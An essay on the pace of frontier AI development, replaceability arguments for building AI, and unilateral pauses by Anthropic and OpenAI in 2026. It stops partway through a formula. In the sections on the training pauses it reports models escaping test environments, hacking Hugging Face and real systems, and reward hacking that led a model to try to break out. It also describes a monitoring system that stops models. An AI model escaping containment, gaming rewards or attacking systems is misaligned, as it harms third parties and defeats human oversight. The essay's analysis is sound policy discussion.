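In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic had its own models rate the work to get these figures. The models may have overstated Claude's role, but that could explain such steep growth only if their bias changed over the six months.

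METR, by comparison, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing only about twice as fast as before. Both can be true, because speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest of it as slow as ever. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose writing code takes half the time needed to develop a model. Making coding 45 times faster would make development as a whole 1.96 times faster, and even instantaneous coding would only double its speed. For a much larger gain, AI would also have to speed up the other half of the work, which includes choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results.

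The effect can also build up from one model to the next. Suppose a new model takes twelve months to develop, and each model halves the time needed for the next. The models then take twelve months, six, three and so on, so all of them arrive within two years, however many there are. Now suppose six of the first twelve months go on experiments and training runs that faster coding can't shorten, and only the other six months are halved each time. The models then take twelve months, nine, seven and a half and so on, but never less than six. Progress speeds up but levels off at twice the original rate.

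Computing power is therefore the most obvious limit on this feedback. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its work depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". More chips let a company run more experiments at once and finish some training runs sooner, so the spending commitments help to remove this limit. AI could also loosen it by choosing better experiments, which would waste less computing time. The feedback is also limited because improvements tend to get harder to find and people still have to check the work, which takes longer as models produce more of it.

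A company can use AI to speed up its own research even without a rival, but somebody has to decide to do it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making "closing the loop", in which AI develops its own successors, the company's core business plan, and as claiming that the company will lose to its competitors if it fails. Using AI in research makes it easier to move faster, but most of the reasons to want speed come from competition and money.

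If Anthropic left the field, the other companies would keep speeding up their research with their own models. They might lose a little speed, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft also buy access to Claude. If all the companies slowed together, each could still build the next model with fewer people and less money than the last, so limits on staff or budgets would hold them back less and less. A limit on computing power for research would stay effective longer, because AI can't yet replace experiments. Kokotajlo wants the companies to stop using their computing power to improve models, which he expects would force a slowdown.

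## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

If one frontier company closed, its rivals would hire much of its staff and could rent the chips it left behind. Many people in the industry conclude that refusing to build advanced AI achieves nothing. Altman reasoned this way when he proposed OpenAI to Musk in 2015. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Other people are able and willing to build the same technology.
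2. They would build it about as soon.
3. They would build it no more safely.
4. Abstaining therefore achieves nothing, so it is acceptable to join, or even a duty.

These premises don't establish a duty to join. If others would build AI just as safely, joining makes no more difference than abstaining. Founders who feel obliged to build AI must therefore also believe that others would build it less safely, and most founders of the frontier companies did believe this.

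### Who else could build it

If any one American company dropped out today, another could build comparable models within months. Anthropic and OpenAI are about level. Estimates of xAI's lag behind the leaders earlier in 2026 ranged from three to seven months.

Developers that publish their models' weights are not far behind either. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its capabilities index, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British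 government estimate of four to seven months for the same skill. These comparisons leave out the stronger models that companies keep to themselves, so open-weight models may be further behind the true frontier.

The American lead over China may be growing. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, says it was three to six months until recently. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on copying could extend it to nine months. This is a forecast, and even a nine-month lead is short for anyone hoping to postpone advanced AI by decades.

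Chinese developers are much further behind in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined satellite images of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment on the roofs, and its chips from Huawei's sales. The chips in operation are equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times that capacity, and the interval puts the Chinese site at roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

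One data centre isn't representative of a whole country, but chip production also suggests that Chinese developers have much less computing power than their rivals. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips, which they smuggle in or rent abroad, so their shortage is less severe than that figure implies. Even so, it is surprising that they are only months behind.

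### Whether followers could keep going without the leader

Part of the explanation is that developers who are behind copy those ahead. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the output of a better one. For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. This partly makes up for the chips they can't buy.

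A follower that keeps pace by copying the leader might go much more slowly alone. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, instead of how large it is now. They distinguish what China develops with its own chips, staff and data from what it gets from the United States. The American contribution includes distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, and the help Chinese researchers get from using American models.

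In an invented example, a follower is nine months behind the leader and gets half of its speed from copying. When the leader stops, the follower can still copy everything the leader has released, so it reaches the leader's last model after nine months. It then continues alone at half speed, so the next year's worth of progress takes two years. The follower therefore needs 33 months to build a model that the leader would have built in 12. Stopping delays the model by 21 months, even though the leader was only nine months ahead.

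This is a good reason to doubt that China would build the same AI about as soon if the whole American industry slowed down. It is little help in predicting what would happen if one company left, because if only Anthropic stopped, Chinese developers could copy OpenAI and Google instead.

### How much time one departure buys

Replacement is the part of an abstainer's contribution that others then supply. Suppose a company provides a share s of the field's pace, and when it leaves, others replace a fraction r of what it did. A year's progress then takes

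1 / (1 − s(1 − r)) years

The table gives the result for an invented company that provides 30% of the pace.

| Replacement | Field's new pace | Extra time for a year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | none |
| 80% | 94% | 23 days |
| 30% | 79% | 3.2 months |
| None | 70% | 5.1 months |
| −50% | 55% | 9.8 months |

Replacement is negative when a company's exit leads its competitors to do less too, because its presence was making them hurry. In Gan's model, two companies slow down somewhat when a third nearly stops its research.

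Nobody has measured how much of a frontier company's work rivals would take over if it stopped. The share is probably high today, since its staff, chips and investors could all move to a rival. It was probably much lower when OpenAI began. Simultaneous inventions suggest that somebody else would eventually have made the same discoveries, but possibly much later. Before ChatGPT, for example, Google could have trained one giant language model but was not yet willing to. "Someone else will do it" is therefore a better argument for staying in the industry in 2026 than for having founded OpenAI in 2015.

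Later founders are harder to judge. Some critics think Anthropic's split from OpenAI set off the rush of investment that launched xAI and other competitors. Others think ChatGPT would have set it off anyway. If the split was the cause, replacement for Anthropic's founding could be negative, because other companies would have done less without it. If not, replacement could be close to 100%.

The formula also assumes that every company adds to a common pool of progress. If each company works alone, only the leader sets the frontier. If a follower quits, the frontier isn't directly affected, though the leader may feel less pressure to hurry. If the leader quits, the frontier stops advancing until the next company catches up, so its departure delays progress by at most the length of its lead, unless its rivals also slow down. If the top two companies are about level, the delay could be almost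 zero.

Real companies fall between these two cases because they share some methods and keep others secret. The more they keep secret, the less it matters whether a follower leaves and the more it matters how far ahead the leader is.

### Whether the others would be less careful

A small delay can reduce risk less than a small improvement in safety does. Suppose, as in the earlier example about Anthropic, that a year of extra preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe by four percentage points, and that dangerous AI is one year of progress away. If other companies make up 80% of the progress lost when a company leaves, its departure delays dangerous AI by 23 days, which lowers the risk by about a quarter of a point. If they make up only 30%, its departure lowers the risk by about 1.1 points. A company whose good practices cut the overall risk by half a point should therefore stay in the first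 case and leave in the second.

The more replaceable a company is, the less good it has to do to justify staying in the field. But its leaders are poor judges of how much good they do. Most founders thought their own company was more careful than its rivals, which can be true of at most one company. If all the companies are about equally careful, each new one added a competitor without improving safety.

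The argument is more plausible for some employees than for others. If the staff who worry about AI leave a frontier company, it will still exist, but with fewer people who would hire safety researchers or object to a reckless release. Their departure may also slow the company a little, and how much depends on what they were working on. Someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour has a better case for staying than someone who makes training runs more efficient.

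### The weapons scientist's excuse

Building an AI might still be wrong even if others really would build the same one just as soon and just as safely. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but points out, correctly, that someone else will. A hired killer could make the same excuse, and few people would accept it. But Glover finds the argument hard to refute for anyone who, like him, judges actions by their consequences.

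Glover distinguishes the argument that someone else will do it anyway from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat, each from a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later they return, now reluctant to harm anyone, and each takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit decides that he has harmed no one, though the villagers go just as hungry. Glover thinks each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm they do together. Likewise, if a hundred AI researchers each bring dangerous capabilities forward by three days, those capabilities arrive about ten months sooner.

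The weapons scientist has a better excuse than the bandits. If someone equally capable would have taken the job, the scientist does not add even a small harm to the total.

Asking what would happen if everyone did the same doesn't help, because the answer depends on how one describes the action. The world would be much worse if every scientist developed weapons. But this scientist is taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, and if everyone in that position did so, there would be no more weapons than before. Glover credits this point to the philosopher David Lyons and adds that ignoring what others will actually do can cause a disaster, for example if a country disarmed alone and an armed rival destroyed it.

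Glover replies that the excuse leaves out side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful work. Refusing on principle may also make weapons research less respectable among colleagues, whereas a scientist who takes the job and campaigns against such research will look like a hypocrite. Some side effects grow, as in a run on a currency, where each person who sells makes others more likely to sell. Entering or leaving the AI race could start a similar spiral, though Glover warns that it is very hard to predict where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow.

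Side effects can also favour taking the job. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might influence nobody by refusing. Glover admires people who refuse anyway, in the spirit of Solzhenitsyn's remark that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. But he thinks they are wrong to protect their own moral purity when other people will suffer for it.

### Taking a job that someone else would take

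The philosopher William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, applies the same reasoning to careers. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and the next applicant would have saved nine, hiring the worker saves only one extra life a week. Likewise, an engineer at a petrochemical company causes no extra emissions if the next applicant would have caused as many, and the engineer can do a great deal of good by donating most of the salary. MacAskill's historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another owner would have and used the money he made to save 1,200 Jews.

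MacAskill rules out some careers, such as contract killing, even if someone else would take the job. He also considers a trader whose speculation on wheat hurts poor people, possibly different people than another trader would have hurt. If the trader does as much harm as a replacement would have, MacAskill requires the trader's donations to do far more good than the trading does harm.

An engineer who joins a frontier company to make it safer can use this argument only if they speed up AI no more than the next applicant would, or do enough good to make up for the extra speed. That condition is hardest to meet for the people the companies want most. One investor had heard that only about a hundred people know how to build a state-of-the-art model. If so, the next applicant may be much less capable. The argument fits founders even less well, because a founder who stays away leaves no vacancy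 for someone else to fill.

Even for ordinary jobs, the comparison with one replacement is too simple. Todd (2012) points out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that the replacement usually leaves another job, which somebody else fills, and so on down a chain. If an engineer turns down OpenAI, OpenAI may hire from Google, and Google from a university. The field may end up with one fewer experienced engineer, even though OpenAI has filled its vacancy.

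The nonprofit 80,000 Hours once promoted the replaceability argument but later retreated from it. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) says that someone well suited to a job is probably not especially replaceable, and that people need a detailed analysis before they can confidently use the argument to show that they have little impact.

MacAskill also warns that colleagues may gradually corrupt an idealist. He suggests announcing one's intentions publicly, so that abandoning them would be embarrassing. OpenAI announced its intentions in its charter and has so far continued to compete.

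### Harm that people do together

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) describes two men who shoot someone at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed the victim, so neither man makes a difference to the outcome. If only the effects of each act counted, neither man would have done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it causes none by itself.

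The group has to have limits, or it would include people who had nothing to do with the harm. Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Suppose three companies are each able and determined to build a dangerous AI. The world avoids it only if all three stop, so all three belong to the group, and none is excused because the other two would have built it anyway.

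Parfit allowed an exception that a reluctant company might claim. In his example, one man secretly poisons a victim, who will soon die in pain. A second man, who knows this, can save someone else's life only by doing something that also kills the victim, immediately and painlessly. Parfit thought that the second man should do it, though he would not have done it without the poison. A company that joined the race to reduce the danger, and only because others were already racing, could say that it is like the second man. Hassabis's conditional support for a pause fits this claim. But the companies can't all be like the second man. If each would have stayed out had the others done so, none of them is like the first man, and they have failed to coordinate.

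Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do*, a draft from 1988, he wrote that he had never needed to appeal to what people do as a group, because it is enough to ask what each person should expect their own act to achieve. If refraining has no downside, even a slight chance that enough others will also refrain makes refraining the right choice. If refraining alone would make things worse, people have to estimate what the others will do, as in a stag hunt.

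Even a small chance of stopping AI development for years can matter a lot. If a company's departure has a 1% chance of leading the whole field to halt for five years, that adds 18 days to the expected delay, nearly as much as the 23 days in the example with 80% replacement. The company would still have to weigh this delay against the chance that a less careful rival takes its place.

In his draft, Parfit also considers what the two gunmen did beforehand. If they had agreed to shoot, and neither would have shot without the agreement, each acted wrongly by agreeing, because that made the other man's shot likely. This is relevant to founders who entered the field before the race began. A company that helped provoke its rivals can truthfully say today that they would continue without it, but that doesn't excuse the decision that provoked them.

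### If everyone reasons this way

Three companies may each keep building AI because each believes the other two would continue without it. Each is right, but only because the others reason the same way. If each instead believed the others would stop too, and acted on that belief, all three could stop and nobody would replace them.

The same problem affects people who hope to offset the harm their industry does. In reply to MacAskill, a blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre cites a Wall Street veteran's view that the people who packaged mortgages into securities did more damage than all their earnings could undo. Yet each of them could have reasoned that someone else would otherwise take the job, so any donations were pure gain. Safety research at a frontier AI company might play the same role as those donations, and the industry could likewise do more harm than all its safety teams prevent.

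Glover admits that his way of judging actions could do harm if it became popular, because most people don't reason subtly about consequences and tend to favour themselves. That is a serious worry when a founder could become a billionaire by deciding that someone else would build AI anyway.

Freese (2026), in *Competition Is Not an Excuse*, replies that "somebody else will do it" is almost the textbook reason for making collective rules. A rule that works stops everyone else from doing what one developer gives up. Anyone whose only reason for building AI is that others would build it anyway should therefore want such a rule. A company that cites its rivals when asked to slow down, and then lobbies against limits on all of them, helps ensure that those rivals will continue if it stops.

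## What has happened when one company held back

If rivals always do what one company refuses to do, a company that holds back should fall behind without delaying AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each held something back, which provides some evidence about this, but nobody can observe what would have happened if they had gone ahead. They also held back at different stages. When a company delays a release or a training run, its researchers can keep looking for better methods, so only a limit on research slows that search directly.

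| Stage | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Google | Its chatbots | May 2021 to March 2023 |
| Release | Anthropic | The first Claude | Spring 2022 to March 2023 |
| Release | Anthropic | Claude Mythos | April to June 2026, when a safer version came out |
| Training | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks in summer 2026, longer for the largest run |
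| Training | Anthropic | Reinforcement learning on higher-risk tasks | Several weeks in summer 2026 |
| Training | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks from November 2026 |
| Research | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model, announced in November 2026 |

### Google's chatbots before ChatGPT

Google had capable chatbots well before ChatGPT. It described one called Meena in January 2020 and a better one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but did not let the public use either freely. It held them back partly for safety, but also because its leaders thought a chatbot's mistakes would hurt a company of Google's size more than they would hurt a start-up, and because chatbots threatened its search advertising. Two of the engineers behind the project, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left in 2021 to found Character.AI, which opened its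 chatbot to the public in September 2022.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google had held back for years, but that policy ended about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, when the company announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023. Google opened Bard to the public in March and merged Google Brain with DeepMind in April.

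Another company did release a chatbot, which fits the replacement argument. But ChatGPT came out 18 months after Google described LaMDA, and the investment boom did not begin until ChatGPT's release. If a Google chatbot would have set off the same boom in 2021, Google's caution postponed it by up to a year and a half. LaMDA might have attracted much less attention than ChatGPT, though, so the delay could be far shorter. Google also kept training language models and publishing papers about them, so it held back its products much more than its research.

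Waiting cost Google its early lead in chatbots but not its place at the frontier. Few other companies could have afforded to catch up.

### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for internal safety research. In March 2023 it explained that it had begun to offer Claude once the best public models were nearly as capable. The delay lasted about a year, but after ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic was withholding much less that the public didn't already have.

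Competitors could not tell that Anthropic was waiting. OpenAI's leaders reportedly rushed to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, they were reacting to a release that Anthropic had decided against. A public promise to wait might have reassured them, but it would also have confirmed that Anthropic had something worth releasing.

According to *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, a newsletter from August 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-4 by seven months for alignment testing. During that delay, it released ChatGPT, which ran on a weaker model but was enough to start the AI boom.

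### The promise to pause alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to levels of danger, used to commit the company to pausing training if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the safety procedures, regardless of what competitors did. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause development.

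The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic aspires to follow the recommendations too, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Reports that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone are therefore accurate.

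However, the old promise was weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might relax its commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones. In the new version, Anthropic still says it will aim to follow the stricter recommendations when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. This is roughly how a player in a stag hunt should behave, but Anthropic still has to decide when it is confident enough.

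The policy argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reports that an executive made the same point to TIME, saying it didn't make sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". But the policy acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic was predicting the effects of pausing alone without having experienced them.

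In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave another reason, which would apply even without competitors. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they didn't, which made a promise to pause at a set threshold hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

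Anthropic met the safeguards for the first demanding level in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost, but it expected the higher levels to be much harder. The post cites a RAND report that calls the strictest security standard for model weights "currently not possible".

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Yet Anthropic paused or delayed training at least twice in the ten months after it dropped the promise. A company can evidently hold back without having promised to. But a credible promise could let rivals know in advance what to expect, which a pause disclosed weeks later cannot.

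### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found and exploited security flaws in widely used software. Some had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic limited Mythos to chosen organisations. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than 150 had access by June. Anthropic also released a safer version that month, and its head of product management said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" than usual.

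In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of similar concerns about hacking, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Anthropic's example may have made that decision easier, as the race to the top predicts. But OpenAI also had its own reasons. It could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework, and in July its agents had broken into other companies' systems.

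Limiting who could buy Mythos did little to slow Anthropic's own research. Anthropic estimates that AI took over much more of that research during the months when outsiders had limited access. The estimate does not separate Mythos from other Claude models.

### The training pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller training runs continued. *OpenAI Paces the Frontier* describes this as the first time the company had paused training over safety. Altman said that the whole field would need shared standards but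 that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its risk report. Then, on 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning on higher-risk tasks for several weeks.

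Anthropic more likely paused because it had the same problem as OpenAI than because it was following OpenAI's example. Most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, so a pause of several weeks probably began before OpenAI announced its own on 18 August. Anthropic also had its own reason to pause, because Claude models had broken into real systems during tests.

OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Yet Fortune (2026) reported that its researchers were each running more experiments in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Both can be true if many small experiments replaced a few large ones. The count doesn't measure how useful the experiments were, but it shows that a company can pause its largest training run without leaving its researchers idle.

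The pauses did give the companies time to improve their safeguards. OpenAI expanded a monitoring system that alerts staff to suspicious behaviour by a model. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to stop the model. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it monitors, so it uses computing power even after training resumes.

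Anthropic had used an earlier slowdown in a similar way. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. Its staff flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults, such as rewarding a model for cheating, and repaired those tasks before using them again. To see what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems.

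The extra time didn't solve the problem. On 20 September another OpenAI model escaped from a restricted training environment, and the company again paused training of its most powerful models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already called the summer pauses a good first step, but he told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

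OpenAI stayed at the frontier despite these pauses, with its best model about level with Anthropic's in November. But Anthropic had also paused, so this doesn't show what would happen to a company that paused while its rivals continued at full speed.

### Anthropic's November measures

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI companies had to slow the rate at which they improve capabilities. On 30 November he announced what Anthropic would do without waiting for the others, along with proposals for legislation. There were three main measures:

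- Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in capabilities research.

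Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety work by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

The 14-day wait is the shortest of the three but the only one aimed at research. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the wait prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts to improve the next. It also gives people time to study the model. But researchers can keep using older models, and Anthropic decides which new ones advance the frontier.

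Some readers doubted that the pretraining delay was a sacrifice. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Outsiders would need to see Anthropic's earlier training schedule to settle the question.

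The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often put its mission ahead of revenue. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is left with no choice by circumstances.

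### Why a six-week delay shrinks to a few days

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much these measures would delay powerful AI. The two milestones are AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. For the pretraining delay, Lifland gives a single estimate for "dangerous capabilities".

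| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| One six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | |

The pretraining delay shrinks so much because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff can still run experiments, find better methods and improve existing models, and the postponed run can use everything they learn. The new model arrives six weeks late, but it should be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November.

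What the company mainly loses is the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. A simplified calculation, much cruder than the project's model, shows how small this loss can be. Let w be the length of the delay and m the factor by which the new model would speed up research. Without the new model, the researchers do w days of work at the old speed, which would have taken them only w/m days at the new one. The time lost is therefore

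w × (1 − 1/m)

A 42-day delay sets research back by 2 days if the new model would make research 5% faster, and by almost 3 days if it would make research 7.5% faster. The model would have to double the speed of research for the delay to set it back by three weeks.

The calculation would be wrong if progress depended mainly on a sequence of huge training runs, each of which had to wait for the one before. Delaying one run by six weeks would then delay every later run by six weeks. Lifland thinks the project's estimate is only slightly too low.

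A 14-day wait can matter more than one long delay because the company repeats it for each new model. Suppose AI research becomes fully automated after five more models, each of which speeds up research by 25%. A 14-day wait then delays full automation by 2.8 days per model, or 14 days in all, and a 60-day wait delays it by 60 days in all. These inputs are invented to give results near the project's figures. Each wait causes a longer delay late in the process, when each new model speeds up research more.

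The estimates for the longer waits rest on generous assumptions. Lifland assumes the 60 to 90-day wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. If companies could exempt small upgrades, they could make most of their progress that way and rarely have to wait. The figures are also medians of wide distributions. Anthropic has promised the 14-day wait only as an experiment, not for the whole takeoff period.

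Anthropic's measures would delay these milestones worldwide only if no other company reached them first. Since OpenAI is about level with Anthropic, it could cancel most of the delay if it didn't wait. In Gan's model, even a company that almost stops capability research delays powerful AI by only about two months.

A six-week delay could make Anthropic's next model noticeably safer while barely changing when more powerful models arrive. It gives the company's security staff more time to prepare before the model exists and somebody can steal it.

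### What rivals did next

OpenAI responded within hours with an essay by Altman and Brockman, which proposed that frontier companies agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

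In Reece's reading, Amodei worries more about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worry more about how far it goes. The two positions are compatible, but a company could accept OpenAI's limits and still advance as fast as it can until it reaches each one.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Constantin and Lotz, 2026) reports no new delay at OpenAI. OpenAI pointed to its September pause, which it said had come "at a real competitive cost", and argued that cautious companies need shared rules so that they aren't left behind. By early December, Anthropic's clearest example of restraint had produced a counter-proposal from its closest rival but no matching delay. A few days is too short to judge by, since companies plan training runs months ahead and often keep the dates secret.

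A commenter on StanislavKrym's post offered a different explanation for the timing. The commenter guessed that OpenAI's safety problems that autumn had already slowed it by about six weeks, and that Chinese developers were falling further behind as American companies made their models harder to copy. If that is right, Anthropic chose a time when it had unusually little ground to lose to competitors by waiting, and its delay is weak evidence of what would happen if a company waited while a close rival was moving at full speed.

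## Whether a worried company or employee should stop alone

Anthropic's November measures left most of its research running. Some people wanted the company to stop altogether, whatever its rivals did, and its worried employees to resign. From late October to early December 2026, writers who all think AI could kill everyone argued in public about whether either step would help.

### The plan to spend a lead on safety

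Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, sorts the available strategies into two. Plan A is a worldwide pause, which he hopes would last for decades. People would use the time to work on alignment, to make humans more intelligent or to find ways of extending the pause indefinitely. Plan C is for a world where that fails and companies keep racing. It has four steps:

1. The companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead of the others as they can.
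2. When their AI is close to superintelligence, they agree among themselves to pause.
3. They spend the time until the next company catches up on alignment research. Alexander calls this burning the lead.
4. They release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned, just before a careless rival can release its own.

The companies wait until the last step before superintelligence because they could then do their alignment research with extremely advanced models. They could do this work for as long as their lead lasts, whether that is two months or six. Alexander calls the plan dangerous and would much rather have Plan A, but he finds it hard to think of anything better if a pause doesn't come in time.

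He says that until about 2023 most people in AI safety thought a global pause was very unlikely and prepared for Plan C. He thinks they were right to put more work into a pause after ChatGPT drew public attention, but have now gone too far. He calls the position he opposes SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Its supporters, as he describes them, say that a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if its rivals will carry on. They say its worried employees should quit, including those who work on safety and those who think their employer is better than its competitors. They also say a country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries won't.

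He objects that this gives up Plan C for at most a tiny improvement in the chances of Plan A. The objection relies on the premises that a global pause probably won't happen, that careful companies will have a lead worth keeping, that they will use it to work on safety when the time comes, and that resignations do little to bring about a pause.

Decker (2026) supports Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety*. He argues that a company can reduce the danger by monitoring its models more closely during training, or by waiting whenever something looks risky. Both are expensive, so only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. If the leaders paused now, the companies behind would catch up, and everyone would then take more risks. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

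Decker also thinks AI will have no realistic way of killing everyone for at least three years, which weakens his case against a short pause. A company that lost a few months' lead in 2026 would have until 2029 or later to regain it. Google waited almost two years to release a chatbot and still returned to the frontier.

### How much a stop has to achieve

Alexander's trade-off can be written as a formula. Let g be the chance of a global pause and G the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe if there is one. Let C be the chance of avoiding catastrophe without a pause, if the careful companies keep their lead. A careful company's decision to stop raises the chance of a global pause by x. If the pause doesn't happen anyway, the decision lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by d. Stopping then helps overall only if

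x > (1 − g)d / (G − C + d)

The table uses invented numbers, with a 10% chance of a global pause and a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe if there is one.

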